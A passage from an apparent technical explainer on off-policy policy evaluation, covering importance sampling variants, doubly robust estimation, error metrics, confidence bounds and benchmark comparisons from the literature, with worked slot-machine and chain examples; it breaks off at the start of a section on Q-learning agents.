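Suppose a log comes from an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two slot machines, and we want the value of a target policy that pulls the jackpot machine 90% of the time. That value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The log contains too few jackpot pulls for this policy, so each one gets an importance weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each steady pull gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Ordinary importance sampling multiplies each return by its weight and averages:

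$$\hat V_{\text{ord}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i R_i.$$

Peshkin and Shelton, in *Learning from Scarce Experience*, give a short proof that this is unbiased. Write $P_b(h)$ and $P_t(h)$ for the probabilities of a run $h$ under the behaviour and target policies. Then

$$\sum_h P_t(h)\,R(h) = \sum_h P_b(h)\,\frac{P_t(h)}{P_b(h)}\,R(h) = \mathbb{E}_b[wR].$$

The left side is the target policy's value, and the right side is the long-run average of weighted returns in the log. The agent doesn't know the environment's contribution to the probability of a run, but this contribution is the same factor in $P_t(h)$ and $P_b(h)$, so it cancels in their ratio. The ratio is then the product, over the steps of the run, of the target policy's probability for the action taken divided by the behaviour policy's.

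The proof divides by $P_b(h)$, so the behaviour policy must be able to take every action that the target policy takes. If the log came from an agent that always pulled the steady machine, the formula would value the coin-tossing policy at 0.25, when its true value is 0.75. The missing 0.5 comes from the jackpot machine, which the agent never pulls, so more data from the same agent wouldn't correct the estimate.

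### Dividing by the total weight

The weights average 1 in the long run, but in any one sample their average may be higher or lower. Weighted importance sampling, also called self-normalized, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs:

$$\hat V_{\text{wtd}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

With a single run, the weight cancels and the estimate is that run's raw return. The average estimate over many such samples is therefore the behaviour policy's value, whatever the target policy is. For the slot machines, that average is 0.75, while the correct value is 0.95. The average rises to 0.85 with two pulls and 0.94 with ten. *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026) notes that the bias disappears as data accumulate because the average weight converges to 1.

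Weighted importance sampling is biased, but its estimate always stays within the range of the returns in the log. Ordinary importance sampling can give estimates outside that range. For example, if the log consists of a single winning pull of the jackpot machine, the ordinary estimate of the target policy's value is 180, even though no pull pays more than 100.

Ordinary importance sampling also adds noise that the data could have removed. Suppose the target policy always pulls the steady machine, and 7 of the 10 pulls in the coin-tossing log happened to be steady ones. Each has weight 2, so the estimate is 2 × 7 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.7, even though every steady pull paid exactly 0.5. The weighted version gives 0.5. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Importance Sampling with Unequal Support*, study this problem for logs with many samples that the target policy could never produce. Let $c$ be the chance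 that a logged sample is one it could produce. Once we know that the log has at least one of these, the ordinary estimate is no longer right on average. It is too large by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-(1-c)^n},$$

which makes up for the logs with none, where the estimate is 0. Their remedy is to discard the irrelevant samples and rescale by $c$, which is possible when $c$ is known.

*Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (Hanna, Niekum and Stone, 2019) replaces the behaviour policy's true probabilities with the frequencies in the log. In the example, the steady machine's probability becomes 0.7 instead of 0.5, so each steady pull gets weight 1/0.7 and the estimate is 0.5. Estimated probabilities can work better than known ones because they describe the data that the agent actually got, but the method is no longer unbiased.

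The best estimator depends on how noisy the rewards are. *A comparative study of counterfactual estimators* (Nedelec, Le Roux and Perchet, 2017) compares ordinary and weighted importance sampling with a third estimator, which averages each action's rewards separately and weights these averages by the target policy's probabilities. If rewards are fixed and every action appears in the log, the third estimator has no error. If rewards are very noisy, it relies too much on actions with only one or two samples, and ordinary importance sampling is close to the best available. Weighted importance sampling is roughly a blend of the two. The paper shows that the blend depends on how often the target policy takes the action, which has no particular connection with the noise in the rewards, though ideally the blend would depend on that noise.

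A log may also come from several behaviour policies, as when an agent keeps all the data from earlier stages of its training. If each run is weighted by dividing by its probability under the policy that produced it, a run that is rare under that policy gets a huge weight, even if the other policies produce it often. Dividing by the average probability over all the policies avoids this. Nedelec and colleagues prove that the estimate stays unbiased and that its variance is never higher than with the first method.

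No choice of weights can correct an estimate for a reward that hasn't appeared yet. In a bandit that Peshkin and Shelton call "hidden treasure", one action always pays 0, and the other pays −10 with probability 0.99 and 1,090 with probability 0.01, for an average of 1. Their agent reused all its data through importance sampling as it chose which policy to try next. It did much worse when it mostly tried the policy with the highest estimate than when it tried policies at random.

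### Weights over long runs

In tasks with many steps, the weight is a product of one factor per step, so it varies enormously. Suppose a behaviour policy takes each of two actions half the time, the target policy takes one of them 99% of the time, and each run lasts 20 steps. Each step with the favoured action multiplies the weight by 1.98, and each step with the other action multiplies it by 0.02.

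| Deviations in the run | Weight | How often the behaviour policy produces such runs | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 857,638 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 81.8% |
| 1 | 8,663 | 1 in 52,429 | 16.5% |
| 2 | 88 | 1 in 5,519 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 0.88 | 1 in 920 | 0.1% |
| 10 | about 0.00000000000001 | 1 in 6 | practically none |

Runs with at most one deviation account for 98% of the total weight. The chance that 1,000 logged runs include at least one of them is about 2%.

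Suppose every run earns a reward of 1, whatever the agent does. Every policy then has an expected reward of 1, and the ordinary estimate is the average weight. The estimate averages 0.017 in the 98% of logs without a run from the top two rows, and about 50 in the other 2%. Its overall average is exactly 1, consistent with the proof, but its median is about 0.0009. The estimate is skewed as it was for the jackpot machine, even though the rewards here are not random.

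Weighted importance sampling gives the correct estimate in this example because the weights cancel when all returns are equal. When returns differ, its estimate is mostly the return of the logged run closest to the target policy. In a log of 1,000 runs, that is typically a run with three deviations, which may be quite different from the runs the target policy would produce.

### Effective sample size

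A common summary of how unevenly the weight is spread is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size is $n$ if all weights are equal and close to 1 if one weight is far larger than all the others combined. For 100 pulls from the coin-tossing log, half with weight 1.8 and half with weight 0.2, it is 61. For a typical log of 1,000 runs in the 20-step task, it is about 1.1.

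The denominator is closely related to the long-run average of the squared weight, which appears in most proofs about these estimators. Metelli, Russo and Restelli write this average as $I_2$ in *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting*. It is 1 when the two policies are the same and grows as they become more different. For returns between 0 and 1, the mean squared error of ordinary importance sampling is at most $I_2/n$, and in large samples $n_{\text{eff}}$ is close to $n/I_2$. In the 20-step task, $I_2$ is about 703,000, so by this measure about 703,000 logged runs carry as much information as one run of the target policy.

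A high effective sample size doesn't show that an estimate is reliable, because it depends only on the logged samples. Suppose one of two actions always gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. The target policy picks the rewarded action with probability 0.3 and the behaviour policy picks it with probability 0.01, so that action has a weight of 30. A log of 20 samples has an 82% chance of not containing the rewarded action. If it doesn't, every sample has the same weight, 0.7/0.99 or about 0.71, and the effective sample size is 20, the maximum, but the estimated value is 0 and the true value is 0.3. The average weight is a useful second check, since it should be near 1 and is only 0.71. In the 20-step task, it is usually below 0.001.

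### Ranking policies by their estimates

Analysts often use importance-weighted estimates to choose between policies. Comparing plain sample means can be unfair, meaning that it ranks the worse of two policies higher more often than not, and importance sampling can be far more unfair. In Doroudi and colleagues' simplest case, one action pays 0.1 and another pays 1. The behaviour policy takes the better action 10% of the time, and the target policy always takes it. From a single logged sample, ordinary importance sampling gives the behaviour policy the higher estimate with probability 0.9, because the target policy's estimate is 0 unless the logged action is the better one. With one fresh sample from each policy, the behaviour policy would never have scored higher and would have tied 10% of the time.

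With more data the better action is more likely to appear, and here seven samples are enough to make the comparison fair. But if the behaviour policy takes the better action with probability $p$, the comparison stays unfair for as long as

$$(1-p)^n \ge 0.5,$$

and over long runs $p$ can be tiny. If the only rewarding run consists of the same action 50 times in a row, and the behaviour policy chooses between two actions at random, Doroudi and colleagues calculate that a fair choice takes over $10^{14}$ samples.

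Their next example compares two policies whose importance weights have exactly the same distribution, so neither is further from the data than the other. An agent moves along a chain of ten positions for 200 steps. Going left gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the start. Going right gives no reward until the last position, where each further step right gives 10. The behaviour policy goes left or right at random. One candidate policy goes left 99% of the time and has an expected reward of about 198 per run. The other goes right 99% of the time and has an expected reward of about 1,730. With 1,000 logged runs, the worse policy had the higher estimate about 60% of the time under ordinary importance sampling and about 95% of the time under weighted importance sampling.

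The large rewards are rare in the log because an agent moving at random needs nine consecutive steps right to reach the last position. Most of its reward comes from going left. The logged runs that most resemble the better policy have somewhat more steps right than usual, say 120 out of 200. Most of these runs have low returns, since they contain fewer steps left and seldom include a long stay at the last position. The runs that most resemble the worse policy have about 120 steps left and a return of about 120. Weighted importance sampling roughly compares the returns of these two groups, so it nearly always gives the worse policy the higher estimate.

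Under ordinary importance sampling, the size of the weights also matters. Each additional step in the favoured direction multiplies a run's weight by 99, so the policy with the closest matching run in the log usually gets the higher estimate. Which policy has that run is nearly random, and the returns affect the ranking mainly when the two policies' closest runs match equally well. This probably explains why the figure is 60% and not 95%.

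Doroudi and colleagues point out that a person glancing at this log would notice that going right at the end gives a reward of 10. Importance sampling can't use that pattern, because it treats each run as a whole and assumes nothing about how the task works. The same lack of assumptions makes it unbiased for any policy and any task.

### Why short runs win

In a second example from the same paper, the agent starts at random in a chain of 2 steps or a chain of 80. Action X gives a reward of 1 per step in the short chain and nothing in the long one, and action Y does the reverse. The behaviour policy again chooses actions at random, and each candidate policy takes one action, X or Y, 99% of the time. The median estimates over 100 simulations were as follows.

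| | Fresh runs of the policy | Ordinary | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly X | 1.39 | 0.98 | 1.98 |
| Mostly Y | 39.52 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

The paper's table caption gives 100 samples per simulation, but its text gives 1,000, and the abridged 2018 version has the same discrepancy. This barely affects the conclusion, because the long runs contribute practically nothing in either case. A typical 80-step run, half X and half Y, has a weight of about $10^{-56}$, while a 2-step run can have a weight of up to 3.92.

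The estimates therefore reflect only the short chain, where the policy that mostly takes Y earns 0.02 per run. Half of all runs are short, so the ordinary estimate is 0.01. Weighted importance sampling divides this by the total weight, which is also about half of what it should be, so its estimate is about 0.02. Both methods would eventually converge to the correct value, but only once the log contained long runs made up almost entirely of Y.

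This happens even when the target policy produces more long runs than short ones. There are so many possible long runs that each one has a tiny weight, and a log of realistic size contains almost none of the few that matter. The bias toward short runs is particularly harmful where bad policies cause them. Doroudi and colleagues mention students quitting an educational game and users leaving a conversation with a dialogue system, where a policy that drives people away would tend to get the better estimate.

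Their practical remedy computes a separate weighted estimate for each run length, then combines them according to how common each length is in the log. In the two-chain task with 1,000 runs, the ordinary and weighted estimators were already unfair when the long chain had 20 steps, while the new estimator always made the same choice as fresh runs would have. The new estimator assumes that run lengths don't depend on the policy. In another task, where the first action affected how long runs tended to last, it was also unfair for nearly every reward setting. A variant that also estimates how often the target policy produces each length did much better, but it still picked the wrong policy more often than not in one close case.

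There is also a guarantee. For returns that are never negative, ordinary importance sampling is fair between two policies if

$$w_1 V_1^{\max} + w_2 V_2^{\max} \le |V_1 - V_2|\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\ln 2}},$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the largest possible weights, $V_1^{\max}$ and $V_2^{\max}$ the largest possible returns, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ the true values. An analyst who doesn't know the true gap has to assume one, and should decline to choose when the condition fails. In the 20-step task, take two policies that each favour a different action 99% of the time, with returns between 0 and 1 and values that differ by 0.5. The condition then requires about 4 trillion logged runs. The corresponding condition for fresh data requires six runs of each policy. Doroudi and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, so far fewer logged runs might do, but a method based on it would decline most comparisons.

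### Capping the weights

Truncation limits the effect of a few huge weights by replacing every weight above some cap with the cap itself, but it can bias the estimate. In the task with two actions, the rewarded action has probability 0.3 under the target policy and 0.01 under the behaviour policy, so its weight is 30. Without a cap, the estimate averages 0.01 × 30 × 1 = 0.3, which is correct. With a cap of 2, it averages 0.01 × 2 × 1 = 0.02, and more data only bring it closer to 0.02.

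If rewards are never negative, capping the weights can only lower the estimate. If rewards are never positive, capping can only raise it. For example, if the rare action has a reward of -1 instead of 1, the cap reduces the expected loss estimate from 0.3 to 0.02, so a policy that does something harmful 30% of the time appears nearly harmless. Methods for training language models clip similar probability ratios.

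Capping can still be worthwhile when data are scarce. In this task, the capped estimate has the lower mean squared error up to 113 samples because the uncapped estimate varies so much. The sensible cap therefore depends on the amount of data. In the theoretical rule that Metelli and colleagues list for truncation, the cap grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n I_2}$, so both the bias and the variance shrink as data accumulate, which doesn't happen with a fixed cap.

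### Adding a model of the rewards

A different approach is to predict rewards with a model and use importance weights only to correct the model's mistakes. This is doubly robust estimation. For a task with one situation and one step, let $\hat r(a)$ be the predicted reward of action $a$ and $\pi(a)$ its probability under the target policy. The estimate is

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\hat r(a) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\left(R_i - \hat r(a_i)\right).$$

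The estimate is unbiased if either the model or the weights are correct, provided that the model wasn't fitted to the same samples. If the model is correct, the differences in the second term average zero even if the weights are wrong. If the weights are correct, the second term on average cancels the first term's error.

Suppose a model predicts 0.8 for the paying action in the earlier task and 0 for the other. The first term is 0.24. Each appearance of the paying action in the log adds a correction of 30 × 0.2 = 6 before averaging, and since it appears 1% of the time, the corrections average 0.06. The total is 0.3, which is the correct value, and the variance is 25 times lower than with ordinary importance sampling. But a bad model can increase the error. With a prediction of 3, the estimate would still be right on average, but its typical error would be twice that of using no model.

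*Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the need to fit such a model as a nuisance, and the thesis-length treatment it gives relates the method to something simpler. If the model predicts the same reward $\beta$ for every action, the formula reduces to

$$\beta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i(R_i - \beta),$$

which is a baseline correction.

Subtracting a baseline helps because ordinary importance sampling is sensitive to where zero falls on the reward scale. If every reward were 1,000 higher, random variation in the weights would hide any difference between policies, and subtracting a baseline near 1,000 would remove the problem.

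Weighted importance sampling is a special case. If $\beta$ equals the weighted estimate, the second term is zero and the formula returns that estimate. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) argues for choosing the $\beta$ that minimizes the variance instead, which keeps the estimate unbiased only if the baseline $\beta$ doesn't depend on the samples it corrects.

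*Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) reports a simulation with ranked lists of 14 items in which self-normalizing the weights cut the mean squared error of an importance-weighted estimator from 314.8 to 10.6. Its squared bias rose from 1.0 to 4.0, a small increase compared with the drop in mean squared error. Self-normalizing the weights in a doubly robust estimator cut its mean squared error from 128.3 to 6.6.

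Doubly robust estimates don't solve the selection problem. When the log doesn't include the action that earns the reward, the estimate is whatever the model predicts. Doroudi and colleagues state that estimators combining a model with importance sampling must also be unfair, since each method is unfair on its own, but they omit the proof.

### Smoother corrections and what no estimator can do

Metelli and colleagues propose shrinking large weights gradually instead of cutting them off. In the version they mostly test, each weight $w$ becomes

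$$\frac{w}{1-\lambda+\lambda w},$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$ nothing changes. Otherwise no weight can exceed $1/\lambda$, and a weight of 1 stays at 1, so the correction adds no bias when the two policies are identical. The formula also has no sharp corner, which matters to a training method that adjusts the target policy in small steps. Their rule makes $\lambda$ smaller as data accumulate, so the bias fades.

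The smoothed version protects against rare, very large errors. Suppose we want a margin that the estimate's error exceeds with probability at most $\delta$. For ordinary and weighted importance sampling, this margin can grow like $\sqrt{1/\delta}$, while for the smoothed version it grows like $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$. At $\delta = 0.001$, the first is 12 times the second, ignoring constant factors.

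The table shows results for the main methods on the task with the rare rewarded action, using logs of 100 samples. The true value is 0.3, and the typical error is the square root of the mean squared error. The smoothed version uses Metelli and colleagues' rule with $\delta = 0.05$.

| Method | Average estimate | Typical error | Estimate when the paying action is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
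| Weighted | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Capped at 2 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Smoothed | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Doubly robust, with a prediction of 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

The smoothed estimate is heavily biased at this sample size, and the weighted one does slightly better. The smoothed estimate did best in Metelli and colleagues' own simulation, but that comparison mostly measures variance. With 1,000 samples from a bell-shaped distribution, the average error was 5.8 for ordinary importance sampling, 5.1 for weighted and 2.1 for the smoothed version with $\lambda$ tuned from the data. The function being estimated oscillates rapidly and averages almost exactly zero under both the behaviour and the target distribution, so shrinking the weights towards 1 adds almost no bias.

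They also prove a limit that applies to every estimator, and the argument also works for the action with a reward of 1. A log of 100 samples has a 37% chance of not containing that action. Such a log would look the same if the action's reward were −1, but the target policy would then be worth −0.3 instead of 0.3. Any estimate from that log is therefore wrong by at least 0.3 in one of the two cases.

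## How misestimation is measured

Measuring an estimator's bias requires a reference value closer to the truth than the estimates being tested, and logged data usually can't supply one. Udagawa, Kiyohara and colleagues point out in *Policy-Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation* that estimating an estimator's bias from logged data is as hard as estimating the target policy's value.

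### Reference values

Experimenters can get an exact reference if they know every probability in a simulator. For a fixed policy, let $r$ list the expected immediate reward in each situation, and let $P$ hold the probabilities of moving from each situation to each other one. The values $V$ satisfy $V = r + \gamma P V$, which gives

$$V = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} r,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, computed the values of 96 candidate treatment policies for simulated sepsis patients in this way. These values have no sampling error, but they are exact only for the simulator, which describes a patient by diabetes status, four vital signs and current treatments. The same policy could have a quite different value for real patients.

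More often, experimenters run the fixed policy many times and average the returns. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) used 10,000 runs for each reference value. This average still has sampling error. The policy also has to stay fixed, because an agent that keeps learning has a different policy by the last run.

In *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) ran each policy at least 1,000 times and continued until the error bar on its value fell to 0.666. This adaptive stopping rule could bias the reference value when payouts are very rare. For example, if a machine pays 1,000 with probability 0.001, there is a 37% chance of no payout in the first 1,000 pulls. The error bar is then zero, so the experimenter stops with a reference value of 0 instead of the true value of 1. If there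 is one payout in those pulls, the error bar is about 1 and the experimenter continues. High averages therefore come with more pulls, so by the covariance formula the reference value is too low on average.

A third kind of reference is a larger sample of the same sort, as when a study of language-model training compares estimates from 8 answers per prompt with estimates from 128. The measured squared error is about 6% too small if the 8 answers are among the 128, because the two averages then share some sampling error, and about 6% too large if the samples are separate. A larger log from the same behaviour policy is a worse reference, because the actions missing from the smaller log are missing from the larger one too.

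When a log contains data from several policies, an analyst can treat one of them as the target policy. The estimator predicts that policy's average reward from the other policies' data, and the analyst compares the prediction with the average in the policy's own data. Udagawa and colleagues found that choosing an estimator this way often picks the wrong one when the real target policy is very different from the stand-in. Their alternative splits the log into two parts so that the importance weights between the parts resemble those between the behaviour policy and the real target policy. This picked better estimators in their experiments, but it can't supply data on actions missing from the log.

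For language models, the reward is often a judgement, such as how helpful an answer is. The experimenter can then use a held-out judge, which may be a group of people or a second reward model (a network trained, usually on human comparisons, to predict the reward of an output). Scoring more answers reduces sampling error but not the judge's errors. If the judge scores every answer 0.1 too high, a correct estimate looks 0.1 too low. If the judge and the reward model used in training both overrate long answers, comparing their scores won't reveal that error.

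### How many runs a reference takes

The sampling error of an average over $n$ independent runs has a typical size, the standard error, of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the returns. If $\sigma$ is 10, a standard error of 0.25 takes

$$n = \left(\frac{10}{0.25}\right)^2 = 1{,}600$$

runs, and halving it takes 6,400. The jackpot machine's payouts have a standard deviation of 9.95, so even after 1,600 pulls the typical error is a quarter of its true value. A bias much smaller than 0.5 would be hard to tell from luck in such a reference. Measuring the difference between two policies to the same precision takes 3,200 runs of each, because both references add error.

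This calculation assumes a finite variance. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) tests two methods on rewards drawn from a distribution with a mean but infinite variance, where extreme values are common enough to distort averages even in large samples. In all 400 trials, a method that estimates the whole distribution of returns put the mean between −0.2 and 0.2. A notable share of estimates from a standard least-squares method fell outside that range.

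### Mean, median and absolute error

After choosing a reference, the experimenter must decide how to summarize the errors. The table summarizes them for three ways of estimating the jackpot machine's value of 1 from 20 pulls. The third is the agent whose prior is equivalent to one win in 100 earlier pulls, which happens to be exactly right for this machine.

| Estimator | Mean error | Median error | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error |
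|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 0 | −1 | 1.64 | 2.22 |
| Always answer 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Posterior mean | 0 | −0.17 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The sample mean has a mean error of zero, although 82% of agents that use it value the machine at 0. The median error shows that most of these agents estimate too low, but it is the same for an agent that ignores its data and always estimates too low. An experimenter who reports only the mean error therefore can't distinguish an estimator that is usually too low and occasionally far too high from one that is always right, and one who reports only the median error can't distinguish it from one that is always too low.

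The agent that always answers 0 scores better than the sample mean on absolute error. The constant guess that minimizes average absolute error is the median of the quantity being guessed, so this measure tends to give better scores to estimators that ignore rare, large payouts. Neither absolute nor squared error shows whether estimates are too high or too low.

The mean error is hard to measure when estimates are very skewed. In the 20-step task from the previous section, only about 2% of 1,000-run logs contain a run with one of the huge weights that make ordinary importance sampling unbiased. An experimenter who repeats the test on ten logs has an 82% chance of seeing no such run. In that case, the average estimate would be about 0.02 when the true value is 1, and an unbiased estimator would appear to underestimate by 98%.

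Voloshin and colleagues divide the mean squared error by the square of the true value so that they can compare tasks with different reward scales. This relative error grows without limit as the true value approaches zero. Adding 1,000 to every return can also make it much smaller, even though the absolute error stays the same. Fu and colleagues instead rescale the values so that the worst candidate policy is at 0 and the best is at 1. This avoids both problems but makes the error depend on which other policies are in the comparison.

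### Rankings and the selected option

Analysts often only want to know which policy to deploy. Rank correlation measures how well the order of the estimates matches the order of the true values, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse, and ignores the size of the errors. Tang and Wiens fitted a model of the sepsis simulator to logged data and used it to score the 96 policies. The scores were almost all near 0 and consistently too low, but their rank correlation with the true values was 0.66.

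Regret is the value lost by deploying the policy that scored best:

$$\max_k v(\pi_k) - v(\pi_{\hat k}),$$

where $\hat k$ is the policy with the highest estimate. An agent that pulls each slot machine 20 times and then picks the one with the higher average has an average regret of 0.41, since it loses 0.5 whenever it picks the steady machine. Regret can be zero even if every estimate is wildly wrong, and it is always small when the candidates are about equally good. Some experimenters also report the regret from the best of the five top-scoring policies. In Tang and Wiens's study this was near zero for every method, but someone still has to find out which of the five is best.

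Averaging over all options hides the error that matters most for deployment, which is the error in the selected option's estimate. Suppose an experimenter tests the eight losing actions with one draw of each. The average error over all eight is 0, but the highest estimate is too high by 1.42 on average, while the other seven are too low by 0.20 on average. Measuring the error for the selected action takes fresh runs of that action that were not used to select it.

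### Which estimators fail where

Voloshin and colleagues compared 33 off-policy estimators in eight environments. Besides importance sampling, they tested direct methods, which predict the target policy's value without weighting whole runs, and hybrids of the two, such as doubly robust estimation. Fitted Q-evaluation, a common direct method, repeatedly trains a network to predict the next reward plus the network's previous estimate of what the target policy would earn afterwards.

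No estimator performed best in every condition. The most reliable, a hybrid that combines doubly robust corrections with values from fitted Q-evaluation, came within 10% of the best result in only 30% of the conditions. Fitted Q-evaluation alone did so in 23.7%, and the recommended form of importance sampling in 4.7%. Direct methods did comparatively well in noisy environments or with little data, while hybrids did better when the model couldn't represent the task properly. In Enduro, a video game with runs of 1,000 steps, no direct method convincingly beat the plain average of the logged returns.

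They also compared the effect of longer runs, commonly believed to be the main cause of failure, with that of a larger difference between the policies. Starting from short runs and similar policies, they increased either run length or the difference between the policies, by amounts that raised the largest possible importance weight equally. Longer runs increased the error about 10-fold, and the larger policy difference increased it about 100-fold.

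Fu and colleagues found a similar effect in simulated robot control. The average rank correlation was 0.69 when the target policies had been trained on the same data that the estimators used, and 0.25 when the policies came from elsewhere and the data covered fewer of their actions. Importance sampling did worst in the first setting. In the second, it ranked policies better than fitted Q-evaluation did, although fitted Q-evaluation had lower absolute error and regret. On some tasks, fitted Q-evaluation severely overestimated poor policies, while a learned model of the environment gave all policies similar values.

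The poor results for importance sampling may partly reflect how Fu and colleagues built their benchmark. Many target policies had little or no randomness, and the estimators had to learn the behaviour policy's probabilities from the data. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) used more varied policies with added noise, and found that importance-weighted and doubly robust estimates were more accurate than in the earlier benchmark. It also notes that online shops and music services can easily log the behaviour policy's true probabilities.

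Later work has concentrated on models that simulate the target policy's runs. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) still uses Fu and colleagues' benchmark, and reports that another learned simulator, Energy-based Transition Models, performed best on it by a significant margin at the time. *STITCH-OPE* (2025), which generates runs with a diffusion model, gets its reference values by running each target policy. Both papers report the size of the error, rank correlation and regret. None of these measures distinguishes overestimation from underestimation, and neither does Voloshin and colleagues' relative error. Fu and colleagues noticed the overestimation of poor policies in scatter plots of estimates against true values.

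### Lower bounds on value

Without a reference, an analyst can still ask for a number that the true value exceeds with, say, 95% confidence. The simplest such bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If every weighted return lies between 0 and $M$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the value is no lower than

$$\hat V_{\text{ord}} - M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

In the earlier example, the rewarded action has a weight of 30. With 100 samples and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 3.67 below the estimate, although every policy's value in this task is between 0 and 1. Reducing this margin to 0.1 takes about 135,000 logged samples, compared with 150 samples from the target policy. In the 20-step task, a margin of 0.1 would take about 110 trillion logged runs.

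The bound is loose because it has to hold even if the largest weight occurs just often enough to matter and hasn't yet appeared. Narrower intervals exist, but they can fail in that case. Suppose the rare action earns −1 instead of 1. In the 37% of 100-sample logs that don't contain it, the usual interval (the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors) has zero width and puts the value at exactly 0, when the true value is −0.3.

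Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, start from the weighted estimate, which can't leave the range of the rewards. For $x \geq 2$, their bound holds with probability at least $1-2e^{-x}$:

$$v \ge B\,(\hat V_{\text{wtd}} - \epsilon) - \sqrt{\frac{x}{2n}},$$

with negative results replaced by 0. Here $\epsilon$ measures how much a few samples dominate the total weight, and $B$, at most 1, corrects for the bias of weighting. The analyst computes both by simulating fresh actions from the behaviour policy, whose probabilities must be known. The theorem covers one-step tasks in which exactly one action earns 1 in each situation and the others earn 0.

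In Kuzborskij and colleagues' experiments, this bound was tighter than its main competitors and led to better policy choices. It can still be too loose for practical decisions. Even when the two policies are identical, the theorem's constants put the 95% bound about 0.30 below the estimate with 1,000 samples and 0.09 below with 10,000. To show that a new policy with an estimated success rate of 55% is better than an old one that succeeds 50% of the time, an analyst needs a bound less than 0.05 below the estimate.

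### Choosing extra tests

If the log has too little data, a few well-chosen new runs can improve the estimate more than a better estimation method can. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) proposes a way to choose these extra runs, called probes. The policy that generates the probes need not be the target policy.

Let $d(s,a)$ be the share of time, after discounting, that the target policy spends taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $q(s,a)$ be the corresponding share in the log and probes together. The method chooses probes that minimize

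$$\Psi = \sum_{s,a} \frac{d(s,a)^2}{q(s,a)}.$$

This is the average squared importance weight, where each weight applies to an individual situation and action instead of a whole run. It equals 1 when the data match the target policy and becomes very large if the target policy often does something that the data barely contain.

The task with the rare rewarded action shows why running the target policy may not be the best test. The target policy takes that action 30% of the time, but a typical log of 100 samples contains it once, so $\Psi$ is 9.5. Five more samples from the target policy would reduce $\Psi$ to 5.1 on average, while five of the rare action would reduce it to 2.1, because the log already has many samples of the other action.

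In tasks with many steps, a probe has to reach a situation before it can test an action there, so Li and colleagues consider only patterns of visits that some policy could produce. They first estimate from the log how the environment responds to actions, then run the probes in three rounds and update these estimates after each.

The first experiment uses a grid of 15 squares with a wall between the start and the goal. The logged agent mostly stays on the wrong side of the wall. The target policy's value is 3.016, and estimating it from 100 logged runs alone gives a typical error of 2.97, hardly better than always answering 0. The table shows the typical error after adding new runs.

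| Runs added | Random actions | Target policy | Designed probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.91 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 2.72 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 1.97 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 200 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Five designed probes remove about 90% of the error, but by 50 runs, running the target policy itself works almost as well. Adding more logs from the old agent did not reliably reduce the error. With per-decision importance sampling, which weights each reward only by the actions that led up to it, the mean squared error was 9.7 with 100 logged runs, 1,661 with 200 and 294 with 500. Each figure is an average over 50 repetitions, so one estimate that was off by 288 could explain the jump to 1,661, even though no run can return more than about 15.

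The advantage of designed probes lasted longer in a simulated moon landing, where Li and colleagues used 20,000 fresh runs to calculate a reference value of about 14. With 1,000 logged runs, the typical error was 11.0. Adding 200 runs of the target policy reduced it to 7.4, while adding 200 designed probes reduced it to 4.9. In a driving simulator built on real traffic records, adding 50 probes to 1,000 logged runs cut the error from 0.038 to 0.011, while adding 50 target runs cut it to 0.023. Designed probes had the lowest error in six of the seven driving settings, and target runs had the lowest error in the setting with the smallest log.

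The main comparisons omit the plain average of the target runs' returns, which would need neither logs nor weights and would be a natural choice once an analyst can collect a few hundred runs. The method estimates expected reward, so it isn't designed to measure very rare failures. All three experiments took place in simulators, where a probe that steers an agent into unfamiliar situations can do no damage.

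## Experiments with agents that play games and control simulated bodies

Video games make it cheap to compare estimates with results. An experimenter can record how much reward a trained agent predicts, let it play on, and count how much it gets. Most of these experiments use Q-learning or a variant of it. Written out in full, the Q-learning update changes the estimate $Q(s,a)$ to

$$Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right],$$

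where the step size $\alpha$ determines how far the estimate moves towards its target. The maximum is the agent's estimate of everything it will earn from the next situation, $s'$, onwards. An equivalent way to write it is

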